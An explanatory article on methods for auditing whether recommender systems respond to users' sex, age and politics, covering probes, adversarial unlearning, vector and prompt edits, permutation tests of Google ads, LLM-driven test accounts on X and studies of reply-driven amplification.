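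Plain accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. About 72% of the users in MovieLens-1M, a widely used set of film ratings, are men, so a probe that always predicts "man" is right 72% of the time. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports 76.4% accuracy at predicting gender from this dataset's recommendation lists, only about four points better. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of men and the share of women that the probe classifies correctly, so always predicting "man" scores 50%. Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that the probe gives a random woman a higher "woman" score than a random man, and guessing scores 0.5.

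### Training a recommender to hide sex

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tried to remove information about users' sex from an autoencoder's vectors. They added a second network, the adversary, and trained it to predict the user's sex from the vector, while training the encoder to make those predictions worse. The encoder and decoder still had to reconstruct the user's history, which prevented the encoder from discarding all the information.

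After training the recommender, Ganhör and colleagues froze it and trained a new probe. They tested both the probe and the recommendations on users not in the training data.

| | Films (MovieLens-1M) | Music (LFM-2b) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,040, of whom 28% women | 19,972, of whom 22% women |
| Items | 3,416 films | 99,639 songs |
| Probe's balanced accuracy, ordinary model | 0.707 | 0.717 |
| Probe's balanced accuracy, adversarial model | 0.572 | 0.609 |
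| Recommendation quality, ordinary model | 0.621 | 0.211 |
| Recommendation quality, adversarial model | 0.593 | 0.206 |

Chance is 0.5, so adversarial training removed about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing for films and half of it for music. The new probe also consistently outperformed the adversary. On the film data the adversary was close to chance, so a developer who looked only at the adversary would have concluded that the information was gone.

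The quality measure is NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. It fell by 4.5% for films and 2.4% for music, but the comparison is slightly unfair. Ganhör and colleagues stopped training the ordinary model at its best point, but chose the adversarial model for how well it hid users' sex. That usually meant a version from the end of training, when quality had already declined. The adversarial model had no significant loss compared with an ordinary model from the end of training. So hiding sex may itself reduce quality very little, though a developer still has to find a version that both recommends well and hides sex well.

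*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extends the approach to several attributes at once.

### When the vector reveals more than the list

Ganhör and colleagues took their probe's success on the ordinary model as confirmation that its recommendations were biased too. They didn't compare the lists that men and women received, so this was an assumption.

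In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) trained autoencoders on MovieLens-1M, using different methods and strengths of hiding sex and age. They then tried to predict each trait from the model's vector for each user and, separately, from the user's top 40 recommendations. For one of their two methods of predicting from the recommendations, they calculated the share of each film's audience that belonged to the smaller group, such as women, and took the median over the user's list.

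For both sex and age, as the models hid more, the AUC for the lists approached 0.5 while the AUC for the vectors was still about 0.6. Models with the same vector AUC could also differ considerably in how much their lists revealed. The vectors therefore contained information about sex and age that mostly did not reach the top 40.

A better classifier might have found more in the lists, because Vassøy and colleagues' neural list classifier sometimes missed even simple patterns. The groups' lists may also have differed below rank 40. But information in a vector doesn't have to affect the list. Two vectors can differ in a tiny detail that a probe detects and still produce the same ranking.

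A recommender's lists can correlate with group membership even when it has no user vector. One of Vassøy and colleagues' baselines, for example, recommended to every user the most popular items that user hadn't already chosen. In some simulated datasets, items popular with one group appeared more often in the *other* group's lists, because the first group had already chosen them.

### Is the trait used?

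A probe can show that a trait is decodable (that it can be predicted from the vector), but not that the recommender uses the trait when it ranks. Studies sometimes treat these as the same thing. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) aims for counterfactual fairness (recommendations that don't change with the trait), but measures it by how well a probe can predict the trait.

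*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a more direct test for language models: remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a recommender, the test could work like this:

1. Train a linear probe to find the direction d, of length 1, along which men's and women's vectors differ.
2. Save the recommendations for the unedited user vector u.
3. Erase the trait's direction by replacing u with u − (u·d)d, where u·d measures how far the vector points along d. Or flip it by replacing u with u − 2(u·d)d, if the two groups lie equally far on either side of zero.
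4. Keep the model, the items and any random draws the same, and rank again.
5. Measure how much the list changed, and compare this with the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction.

The last step matters because any damage to a vector may change the recommendations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) includes this control and also checks whether putting the information back restores the original performance. Erasing information tests whether it matters to the model's output, while inserting a different value tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

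Take an invented recommender with three numbers per user. The first two describe taste, and the third is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women. The score for a film is the dot product, which means multiplying each number in the user's vector by the matching number in the film's vector and adding the results. A man with the vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.6) gets these scores:

| Film | Film's vector | Original | Sex erased | Sex flipped |
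|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist film | (1.0, 0.2, 0.3) | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Documentary | (0.7, 0.6, 0) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Musical | (0.5, 1.1, −0.3) | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

The heist film ranks first originally and last after the flip, so this recommender uses the third number. If every film's third number were 0, the scores would be the same in all three columns and the musical would always rank first, even though a probe could still read the user's sex perfectly from his vector. If the films' third numbers were 0.02 and −0.02 instead of 0.3 and −0.3, the scores would differ slightly between columns, but the order would stay the same.

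Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, ran a test of this kind on a fashion recommender trained on Amazon data. They used a second network to break the recommender's vectors into 50 units and had a language model label each unit according to the products that activated it most. They then multiplied the six units that responded to women's clothing by 1.5 or 0.5 and produced new lists of 50 products for 50 users.

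Women's products made up 53% of the original lists, 54% after strengthening the units and 52% after weakening them. That is a change of about half a product per list. The new lists shared 97% of their products with the originals. The share moved in the expected direction, and weakening the units led to fewer bras and more jeans. But Alfasi and colleagues compared the edited lists only with the originals, so we don't know whether editing six random units would have changed the share of women's products just as much.

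These units also represent kinds of product, not the shopper's sex. A man who often buys dresses as presents would presumably activate them too. A direction found by a probe has the same problem. If women in the data watch more musicals than men, the direction that separates the two groups partly measures a liking for musicals, and erasing it removes some of the information about that liking.

A recommender that receives only histories can't completely separate a user's sex from their behaviour. A man and a woman with the same history get the same vector, apart from any random noise, so the vector contains nothing about sex beyond what their behaviour suggests. The test can show that the ranking uses the part of behaviour that predicts sex, but not that it would treat a man and a woman with the same history differently, because this recommender never does.

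### Editing the prompt of a language model

A recommender built on a language model receives the user's film history as text and writes recommendations. A researcher can therefore add a sentence about the user to the prompt and vary the trait it states, while leaving the history unchanged.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B as recommenders. They sampled up to 600 users from each of two datasets, MovieLens-1M and Last.fm 1K, and gave the models 25 films or songs from each user's history. One version of the prompt contained only the history, and others added a true sentence about the user's gender, age group or both, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." They also reworded the original instruction in three ways without mentioning the user's identity, because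 language models often change their answers when the wording changes.

The study compared the top 20 recommendations on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, giving more weight to the highest ranks. For GPT-5.6 Terra and films, rewording the instruction changed the list by 0.495 on average, and adding the identity sentence changed it by 0.571. The identity sentence had the larger effect in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.027 to 0.076. Without the rewording control, an auditor could have attributed the whole 0.571 to gender and age.

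The direction of the change is better evidence that the models responded to the stated trait. Gan and Dong scored each film's popularity within a group, with the group's favourite at 1, and subtracted the film's popularity among all users. Adding the identity sentence raised the average difference by 0.055 to 0.060 for films, so the lists moved towards the tastes of the user's own group. Music lists did the same. An irrelevant sentence, such as one about the user's phone, would have been a fairer control, because the identity prompts added a sentence while the control prompts reworded the instruction.

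Random choices during text generation can also make two lists differ. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) controls for this by using the same random draws for both versions of a prompt, which fits the definition of responding that holds chance events fixed. Test results may not carry over from one type of content to another. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), stating a gender affected news recommendations more than stating an age did, but age had the larger effect on job recommendations.

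Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, gave six open-weight language models pairs of prompts that differed only in a short description of the user, such as "a woman" or "a man", and measured how much the models' internal vectors and recommendations changed. The two changes were only weakly related, with an average correlation across the models of at most 0.22 for any combination of trait and dataset. Some users' lists changed completely even though their vectors had barely changed.

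Lu and colleagues then erased the gender direction from several layers of Qwen3-32B. The difference between the "man" and "woman" vectors became almost eight times smaller, but the difference between the two film lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. Lu and colleagues think the edit can destabilise the model's output. An auditor who saw only that erasing gender changed the list might have concluded that the model had been relying on gender, when the edit may have just disrupted the model. Erasing a random direction of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

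### Edits that describe no possible user

A sceptic might argue that we can't learn anything about real people from edited vectors and prompts. Flipping the sex direction for a devoted war-film fan may produce a combination of numbers that no viewing history could. The model was never trained on anything like it, so its recommendations could be arbitrary.

This is a serious problem for large edits. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) plots edited user vectors among those of 1,000 real users, and stronger edits move the vectors closer to the films most associated with the chosen concept. When the edits strengthened interest in the director David Lynch, the vectors converged on *Blue Velvet* and *Mulholland Drive*. A researcher can reduce the problem by making small edits and discarding vectors that are unusually far from any real user's. However, a two-dimensional plot can't guarantee that a vector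 is realistic, because it leaves out most of the vector's dimensions.

Many edits to a user's sex are probably realistic. The probe for Ganhör and colleagues' ordinary film model had a balanced accuracy of about 71%, so it misclassified roughly three in ten people. Many women have histories that look typical of men, and vice versa. A prompt that describes a fan of war films as a woman may be false for that user, but it describes someone who could easily exist.

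Editing a user's history is safer than editing the vector, because the model still receives a history that someone could have. Two of the methods that Vassøy and colleagues tested hide a trait by adding films to the history or removing them, and the encoder then produces the vector as usual. But these edits also change the evidence about the user's taste, so a change in the recommended list could be due to either the trait or the taste.

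Gan and Dong avoid the objection by adding only true information. Every combination of history, gender and age in their prompts belongs to a real person in the dataset. Their experiment therefore measures what happens when a system is given a user's actual gender or age, but not what the same system would recommend if it were given a different one.

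## X tested with matched accounts

Researchers outside X can't edit the vector that its software holds for a user, but they can compare test accounts that behave alike but declare different birth dates. They also need to estimate how much the accounts' feeds would differ by chance. Computer scientists developed a way to estimate this for Google's ads before anyone tried it with X's feed.

### Browsers as experimental subjects

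*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) starts with a standard question in computer security, whether secret information that enters a system can affect what an outsider sees. Security researchers usually answer it by reading the code, or by running the program twice from the same starting point and changing only the secret. Neither method works for outsiders studying Google, because they can't read its code or reset it to an earlier state.

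They proved that an outside observer can never be certain of the answer, because a system that ignored its inputs could have shown the same ads by coincidence. But they proved that information flows from an input to an output exactly when changing the input, with the other inputs held fixed, has a causal effect on the output. Researchers can therefore test for it with randomised experiments, as they do to measure the effects of drugs whose workings are unknown.

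Tschantz and colleagues treated each browser, with its own cookies and history, as one subject, like a patient in a drug trial. They could have counted thousands of individual ads instead, but consecutive ads weren't independent. Browsers that reloaded a news page 200 times got one set of ads for a while and then switched to another. Even separate browsers affected each other. In one trial, browsers running alone saw 37 different ads in total, while browsers running alongside seven others saw 25. Three more trials showed the same pattern.

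### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test works even when subjects affect each other. Suppose six X accounts follow the same people and react to posts in the same way. A researcher draws lots to decide which three declare an age of 55 and which three declare 25, then counts the political posts among the first 50 that each account sees. (The numbers are invented.)

| Declared age | Political posts seen by each account | Total |
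|---|---|---|
| 55 | 14, 17, 19 | 50 |
| 25 | 9, 11, 15 | 35 |

If declared age has no effect, each account would have seen the same number of political posts whichever age it drew. Drawing lots would only have decided how the six numbers were grouped. There are 20 ways to choose three accounts out of six, and only two of them give the "55" group a total of 50 or more: the actual draw and the one that puts 15, 17 and 19 together. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large in 2 cases out of 20, which gives a p-value of 0.10. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

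With three accounts per group, the test could not have reached significance, because even the most extreme result has a p-value of 1/20. With five per group, the accounts can be split in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.004.

Tschantz and colleagues tested whether Google's ads responded to an interest in cars. Five browsers visited car websites while five others waited, and then all ten collected ads. The number of ads containing words such as "BMW" differed significantly between the groups in 18 of 20 repetitions. The researchers then repeated the experiment with both groups idle, so that there was no effect to find. Each permutation test gave one false alarm, while a chi-squared test, a common method that treated every ad as independent, gave 12.

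### A declared gender and a job ad

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used the same method to test a declared trait, gender, rather than a behaviour such as visiting car websites. Google's Ad Settings page let people see and change the gender Google had recorded for them. The researchers' software, AdFisher, opened 1,000 fresh browsers and randomly set half to male and half to female. All of them visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* site.

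The researchers' equipment could run only ten browsers at a time, and Google's ads changed from hour to hour. So they assigned genders at random within each batch of ten, and their permutation test swapped gender labels only within batches. This method, called blocking, prevents the test from comparing a browser that ran in the morning with one that ran at night.

The researchers used 900 of the browsers to train a classifier to tell male browsers from female ones by their ads, so they didn't have to guess in advance which ads would differ. The classifier was right for 93% of the other 100 browsers. The permutation test gave a p-value below 0.00005, even after a correction for the five gender experiments. The two ads that best identified male browsers came from a career coaching service and promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male browsers and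 318 times to the female ones.

The declared gender must have caused this gap, because the browsers had otherwise done the same things, but the experiment doesn't show who was responsible. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) considers several possibilities. The advertiser could have targeted men, or rival advertisers could have paid more to reach women, as seems to happen on Facebook. Google's software could also have learned that men were more likely to click. The coaching service denied targeting by gender and said it had asked for well-paid people over 45 with executive experience. More men than women fit that description, but nothing in the browsers' behaviour gave Google a reason to infer that the male and female ones differed in age or income. If Google did use correlations between gender and these traits, it had learned them from real people and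 applied them to the declared gender.

The result didn't hold two months later, when the same ads appeared only 48 times, all on male browsers, and the classifier did little better than guessing. It also didn't hold in an experiment where the browsers skipped the employment sites. Google's response to gender seems to have depended on one advertiser's campaign and on what the browsers had been doing. Datta and colleagues therefore say their method can show that an effect exists but can't rule one out.

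AdFisher could also vary browsing behaviour while keeping declared traits fixed. In one such experiment, half of the browsers visited websites about substance abuse. They then received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre, while the other half received none. Google's settings page listed no interests for either group. One of the visited websites was the centre's own, so the ads may have been a response to that visit rather than to an inference about addiction.

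### The same behaviour with a different signal

A social media feed is harder to test than an ad because it depends on how the user reacts to each post. The tester has to decide what the test accounts will like and read, and those choices can easily vary with the trait. In *Why am I seeing this*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to create imaginary people who differ mainly in one trait, such as income, then load each person's browsing data into a browser to see which ads appear. This lets ordinary people check a hunch about targeting, but the browsing data also vary with the trait.

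Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas, each describing a person's age, gender, location, race, education and politics, and assigned each one to a group of X accounts. A language model, GPT-4o, controlled the accounts and received the same description for every account in a group, so only what X could see about an account varied within the group. This let them measure Δ, the average change in a feed when the signal changes and the user's way of reacting stays fixed.

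GPT-4o's actions can differ between accounts even though its way of reacting to posts is fixed. If X shows angrier posts to accounts that declare an older age, GPT-4o will open more angry threads, and X may respond by showing even more angry posts. These later effects count toward Δ because the changed signal caused them.

The researchers drew the personas' demographic details from US Census data and their politics from Pew Research Center surveys. Eight personas lean left and six lean right. One is a Black woman in Tennessee, aged 18 to 29, with a bachelor's degree and the politics of what Pew calls the "Outsider Left". Some of her accounts kept her original details, while others had an IP address in Arizona, a birth date that made her at least 65, or a man's display name. GPT-4o reacted as the original persona in all of them.

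The researchers planned 80 accounts per persona, 20 with the original signals and 20 for each change, or 1,120 in total. Many failed verification during creation, so only 826 ran, about 15 per group. They ran between November 5 and November 28, 2024, just after the US presidential election, and half were active for 12 days or fewer.

Each account first followed people selected from X's suggestions. It then had eight ten-minute sessions a day, four on the ranked For You feed and four on Following, the chronological feed. For each post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Accounts took some action on 62.5% to 63.7% of posts in all four conditions, which suggests that their behaviour stayed the same when the signals changed.

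### Small average effects

Morosini and colleagues measured what ranking added by subtracting a post type's share of an account's Following feed from its share of the same account's For You feed. If 43% of For You posts and 38% of Following posts are political, this "lift" is five percentage points. They calculated lift for political, left-leaning, right-leaning, toxic and polarising posts, and for posts by authors with large followings. Then they estimated how each signal changed the lift, averaged over the 14 personas.

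Of the 18 average effects (three signals times six types of post), two had p-values below 0.05:

- Declaring an older age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.80 points (p = 0.031). The usual lift was 1.15 points.
- An IP address in a more urban state lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.60 points (p = 0.024). The usual lift was 4.18 points.

Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests, so Morosini and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests. The correction required one p-value below about 0.003 or two below about 0.006, and neither effect remained significant.

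Some of these averages are too imprecise to count as evidence of no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a man's name on political posts runs from −1.45 to +3.25 points. Since the For You feed adds only about five points of political content, an average effect half that size is still possible. The interval for toxic posts is narrower, from −0.69 to +0.49 points.

### Responses that cancel out

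X may respond to a signal even if the signal's average effect is estimated very precisely as zero, because opposite effects on different personas can cancel out. A response in a single situation is enough to show that X doesn't ignore the signal. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each persona's response separately, which gave 42 effects for each type of post (14 personas times three signals). A joint F-test then checked whether the 42 effects together were larger than noise would produce if they were all zero. The test rejected the hypothesis that all 42 were zero for each of the six types of post, and all six results survived the correction for multiple tests. The p-values were below 0.001 for left-leaning, political, toxic and high-reach posts, 0.011 for right-leaning posts and 0.022 for polarising ones.

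This shows only that at least some effects aren't zero, which would also be true if every persona responded the same way. But a shared response would have appeared in the averages, so the two analyses together suggest that responses differ between personas.

Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level. About 13 would be expected by chance, so perhaps half of the 26 are real, but there is no way to tell which. Left-leaning posts had the largest number of significant effects, seven out of 42, although none of the three signals had a significant average effect on them. Most of the variation for left-leaning and polarising posts came from changes in gender and location. Age mattered mainly for toxic posts and for the size of the author's following.

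The 252 tests aren't independent, so false positives can occur together. The three comparisons for a persona all use the same 15 or so unaltered accounts. If those accounts happen to see unusually few left-leaning posts, all three signals will appear to increase them. The types of post also overlap, since every right-leaning post is also political. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 26 or more significant results less than once in a thousand experiments. Because they aren't, the count of 26 is weaker evidence than that probability suggests. The F-tests allow for the shared accounts.

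Conventional methods, including these F-tests, can find too many significant results when groups are small. In *Channelling Fisher*, Young (2018) reanalysed 53 economics papers with randomisation tests, which work like the permutation test above. In the average paper, the number of significant individual effects fell by 13% to 22%, and the number of significant joint tests fell by at least a third. Researchers could check the X experiment the same way, by shuffling the conditions among each persona's accounts thousands of times, recalculating F each time and counting how often it was at least as large as the real one. The four results with p-values below 0.001 have some margin, but the other two could easily become insignificant.

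Such tests also perform badly when the treated units are systematically larger or smaller than the rest, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022). That seems unlikely to matter here, because accounts in every condition were active for about 13 days on average.

A permutation test would also deal with accounts that influence each other, because it doesn't need the usual assumption that accounts are independent. X predicts what someone will do from what similar users did, and accounts with the same persona are about as similar as users can be, so what the unaltered accounts liked may have affected the posts X showed to the altered ones. This would probably make the two groups' feeds more alike and the responses look smaller.

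The experiment happens to include a check for false alarms. One persona's location change was from California to California, presumably between two cities, but the researchers could choose IP addresses only by state, so X had no systematic way to detect the change. Any effects for those accounts should be due to chance, and several significant ones would cast doubt on the experiment's other results.

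### What the tests could have missed

With only about 15 accounts on each side, a comparison within one persona has a margin of error roughly four times as wide as that of the average over all personas. An effect on left-leaning posts, which make up only 6.5% of the Following feed, would probably have to be around three points to be significant. A real effect of one or two points would reach significance only if chance inflated it, so the effects that do reach significance are likely to be overestimates.

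Measuring lift can also hide a response. The accounts declared a birth date before they followed users from X's suggestions, so the suggestions may have depended on that date. Suppose declaring an age of 65 raises the share of right-leaning posts from 15% to 18% in the Following feed and from 19% to 22% in the For You feed. The lift is four points either way, so the measured effect is zero even though the person sees more right-leaning posts in both feeds.

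The six types of post leave out most of what might interest people of different ages. X could show more posts about pensions to accounts that declare an older age without changing the share of any of the six types. Researchers could use AdFisher's approach to detect such differences, training a classifier to predict an account's declared age from the posts it was shown and then testing it on other accounts with the same persona. If its predictions were more accurate than chance, the feed would be responding to declared age, whatever the posts were about.

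### Amplification by political leaning

Morosini and colleagues also compared the two feeds directly. They define amplification as the percentage by which a type of post is more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed:

amplification = (share of For You ÷ share of Following − 1) × 100%

| Type of post | Share of Following, all accounts | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
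|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| High-reach author | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

\* Not significantly different from zero.

"Polarising" posts set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, and "high-reach" authors have more followers than the median author in the sample. Software classified the posts, and the researchers checked its classification of political and polarising content against 200 posts they had labelled by hand.

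The largest gap between the two groups is in toxic posts, but the percentages don't show how many toxic posts each group saw. The overall and group figures allow a rough estimate if every persona had the same number of accounts. On that assumption, toxic posts made up a slightly smaller share of Following feeds for left-leaning accounts than for right-leaning ones (about 3.5% versus 4.4%), but a clearly larger share of For You feeds (about 6.3% versus 4.3%).

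The result is different for high-reach authors, where ranking brought the two groups' feeds closer together. These authors wrote about 80% of the posts in left-leaning accounts' Following feeds but only 44% in right-leaning accounts', because the two groups had followed very different people. In the For You feeds, the shares were about 71% and 61%. The same calculation therefore gives amplification of −11% for left-leaning accounts and +38.4% for right-leaning accounts, which could be misread as X hiding famous authors from progressives and pushing them on conservatives.

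X had data on whom the accounts followed and which posts they liked or opened, but not on their politics, which were specified only in GPT-4o's instructions. The gap in toxic posts is therefore probably a response to behaviour. One possible explanation is that the left-leaning accounts often opened the replies to posts that outraged them, and X counted this as interest.

The experiment can't confirm that politics caused the gap, though, because political leaning, unlike birth date, wasn't randomised separately from the personas' other traits. The eight left-leaning personas also differ from the six right-leaning ones in age, race, education and home state, and X could see or infer some of these. With so few personas in each group, one or two unusual ones could also strongly affect the results.

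The figures for right-leaning posts seem to reflect supply more than the user's politics, since ranking amplified these posts by similar amounts for both groups. Even the Following feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most of the personas lean left. On the accounts' first day, before X had much behaviour to learn from, amplification was already +29.8% for right-leaning posts and −21.7% for left-leaning ones. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions an earlier audit that found a small but consistent skew toward right-leaning authors. X may favour right-leaning posts for everyone, or there may have been a lot of them, and a lot of engagement with them, in the weeks after Donald Trump's election victory.

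### From test accounts to ordinary users

All the accounts were new, so X may have given their birth dates more weight than it would for users with years of recorded behaviour. But a platform may need time to infer a trait the user hasn't declared. When Tschantz and colleagues had two browsers visit websites popular with women or with men, Google took about 30 hours to infer a gender for either.

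Of the three signals, the accounts declared only age. X had to infer location from the IP address and gender from the display name, and the researchers couldn't check whether it did. If X guessed the intended gender for 80% of the accounts and the opposite one for the rest, the measured effect would be only 60% of the effect of its guess. If X didn't try to infer gender from names, the experiment wouldn't measure how it treats people whose gender it knows. X's code from May 2026 attaches a gender guess to feed requests, but X may not have been doing this in November 2024.

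X may also have recognised some of the accounts as automated, even though the researchers added pauses between actions and varied session times. Tschantz and colleagues discuss this problem for Google. If a platform treats suspected test accounts differently, an experiment can still show that the platform responds to a signal, but ordinary users may never experience that response.

The most obvious objection is that GPT-4o doesn't behave like a person. It opened the replies to 57% of posts, which few people would do, and followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 decisions. It judged each post separately, with no memory of the previous ones, so seeing many posts on a topic couldn't make it less likely to engage with another. Morosini and colleagues answer that their method needs behaviour that is the same in every condition and realistic enough to trigger personalisation, but doesn't need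 to imitate a human faithfully.

That answer works for whether X responds to a signal. Accounts with the same persona received the same instructions, so GPT-4o's odd behavior can't explain a systematic difference between those that declared different ages. The answer works less well for the size and direction of the response in real people, because no real user behaves quite like GPT-4o, and the study's results suggest that both depend on how the user behaves.

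## X with real users: stated values, replies and party

The matched accounts on X took some action on more than 60% of the posts they saw. Real users like, repost or reply to only a few per cent, and they do so for their own reasons. Researchers can't compare real users who differ in only one trait, such as birth date. Democrats and Republicans, for example, also differ in age, in whom they follow and in much else. But researchers can ask real users what they care about and check which of the users' actions could be leading the feed to show less of it.

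### Measuring whether a feed matches its user's values

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 US users of X, recruited in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A questionnaire measured how important each person considered the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and chronological Following feed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

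The researchers then took the posts from accounts a person followed and estimated how each post's values affected its chance of reaching the For You feed. The chance rose most for posts about obeying rules (a regression coefficient of 0.023), followed by posts about the security of society (0.021) and tradition (0.017). It fell for posts about protecting nature (−0.003) and caring (−0.012). All these posts came from followed accounts, so differences in what strangers post can't explain the result.

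To measure value alignment, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how much the feed amplified them, ranked them again by how much the person cared about them, and correlated the two rankings. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Here are the five values above with two invented users:

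| Value | Rank by amplification | Rank for user A | Rank for user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying rules | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Security of society | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tradition | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Protecting nature | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Caring | 5 | 1 | 3 |

User A's squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. User B's add up to 16, so ρ = 0.2.

The study's averages, with all 19 values, were much closer to zero:

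| Compared with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts people reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A replication again found a gap between the parties (−0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans). The size of the gap is therefore fairly stable, but it's unclear whether the ranking works slightly for or against Republicans' values.

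Amplification measures how ranking changes the mix of values in posts from followed accounts, which already match people's values. A negative figure therefore doesn't mean that the feed contradicts what its user believes. If 20% of the posts from followed accounts are about caring but only 18% of those that reach the For You feed are, ranking has demoted caring, but caring may still be one of the most common values in the feed. The title of Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) is stronger than the measurement supports.

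The gap between the parties does not by itself show that X responds to party. The paper gives one amplification figure per value, apparently estimated from all users together, and users A and B in the example got very different scores from the same amplification ranks. If X favoured posts about rules and tradition for everybody, and Republicans cared more about both, Republicans would score higher even if X did not respond to party. To find out whether X treats Democrats differently, researchers would need to estimate the amplification of each value separately for each party.

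### From angry replies to more of the same

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies cause the mismatch. People's likes and reposts fit their values well, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against theirs. Replies made up 6.8% of all engagement, but in the weights X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

Suppose a Democrat scrolls past two posts. She has a 10% chance of liking the one she agrees with and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The other makes her angry, so she has a 1% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying. (The probabilities are invented.) With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the scores are

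- agreeable post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.077
- infuriating post: 0.5 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.140

The infuriating post ranks higher. If she replies to it, the reply becomes part of her history. The model might then predict a 2% chance that she replies to the next such post, which raises its score to 0.275. She then sees more of these posts and replies to more of them, which raises their scores again. A Republican who mostly replies to posts closer to his own values would get more posts that he doesn't mind, even if X knew neither user's party.

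The evidence for the loop is thin, though. The researchers recorded engagement for 24 hours after collecting the feeds, which gave them 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to these, about 65 were replies, so the figures for each party are based on a few dozen. The replies also came after the feeds, so they indicate how people usually behave but can't have caused the ranking that the study measured. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger, causal test. One option would be to ask a random half of a group of users to go a month without replying to posts that annoy them, then compare the two halves' feeds.

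The party gap has other possible explanations. Epstein told 404 Media, for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The study also found that posts popular across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that favours popular posts would therefore produce some of the gap even among Democrats who never replied to anything. The matched accounts also suggest this, since X was already amplifying right-leaning posts on their first day, when they had almost no history.

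More than nine in ten of the engagements recorded in the study were likes and reposts, and those matched people's values. Stanford HAI reported that the study found users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but that is true only of replies, at most.

The best evidence that the loop existed is a statement by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. After the study appeared in August 2026, he wrote that X had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". According to 404 Media, he added that X had changed this the month before by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, so the claimed reduction is hard to assess. His statement also covers users in general and doesn't mention a difference between the parties.

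The change would help friends' posts outrank strangers' posts, which presumably included most of the ragebait. But among friends' posts, it makes replies count even more relative to likes. If both posts in the example came from friends and X still used the 2023 weights, the infuriating post's score would rise from 1.8 to about 4.5 times the agreeable post's. Epstein and colleagues measured the ranking of posts from followed accounts, so if "friend" means anyone the user follows, the change could have worsened the mismatch they found.

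### What people say they want

A questionnaire about values is an indirect way to find out what someone wants to read. Someone who cares deeply about kindness may still want news about crime. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) instead asked people about individual posts. They compared revealed preferences (what people engage with) with stated preferences (what people say they prefer when asked).

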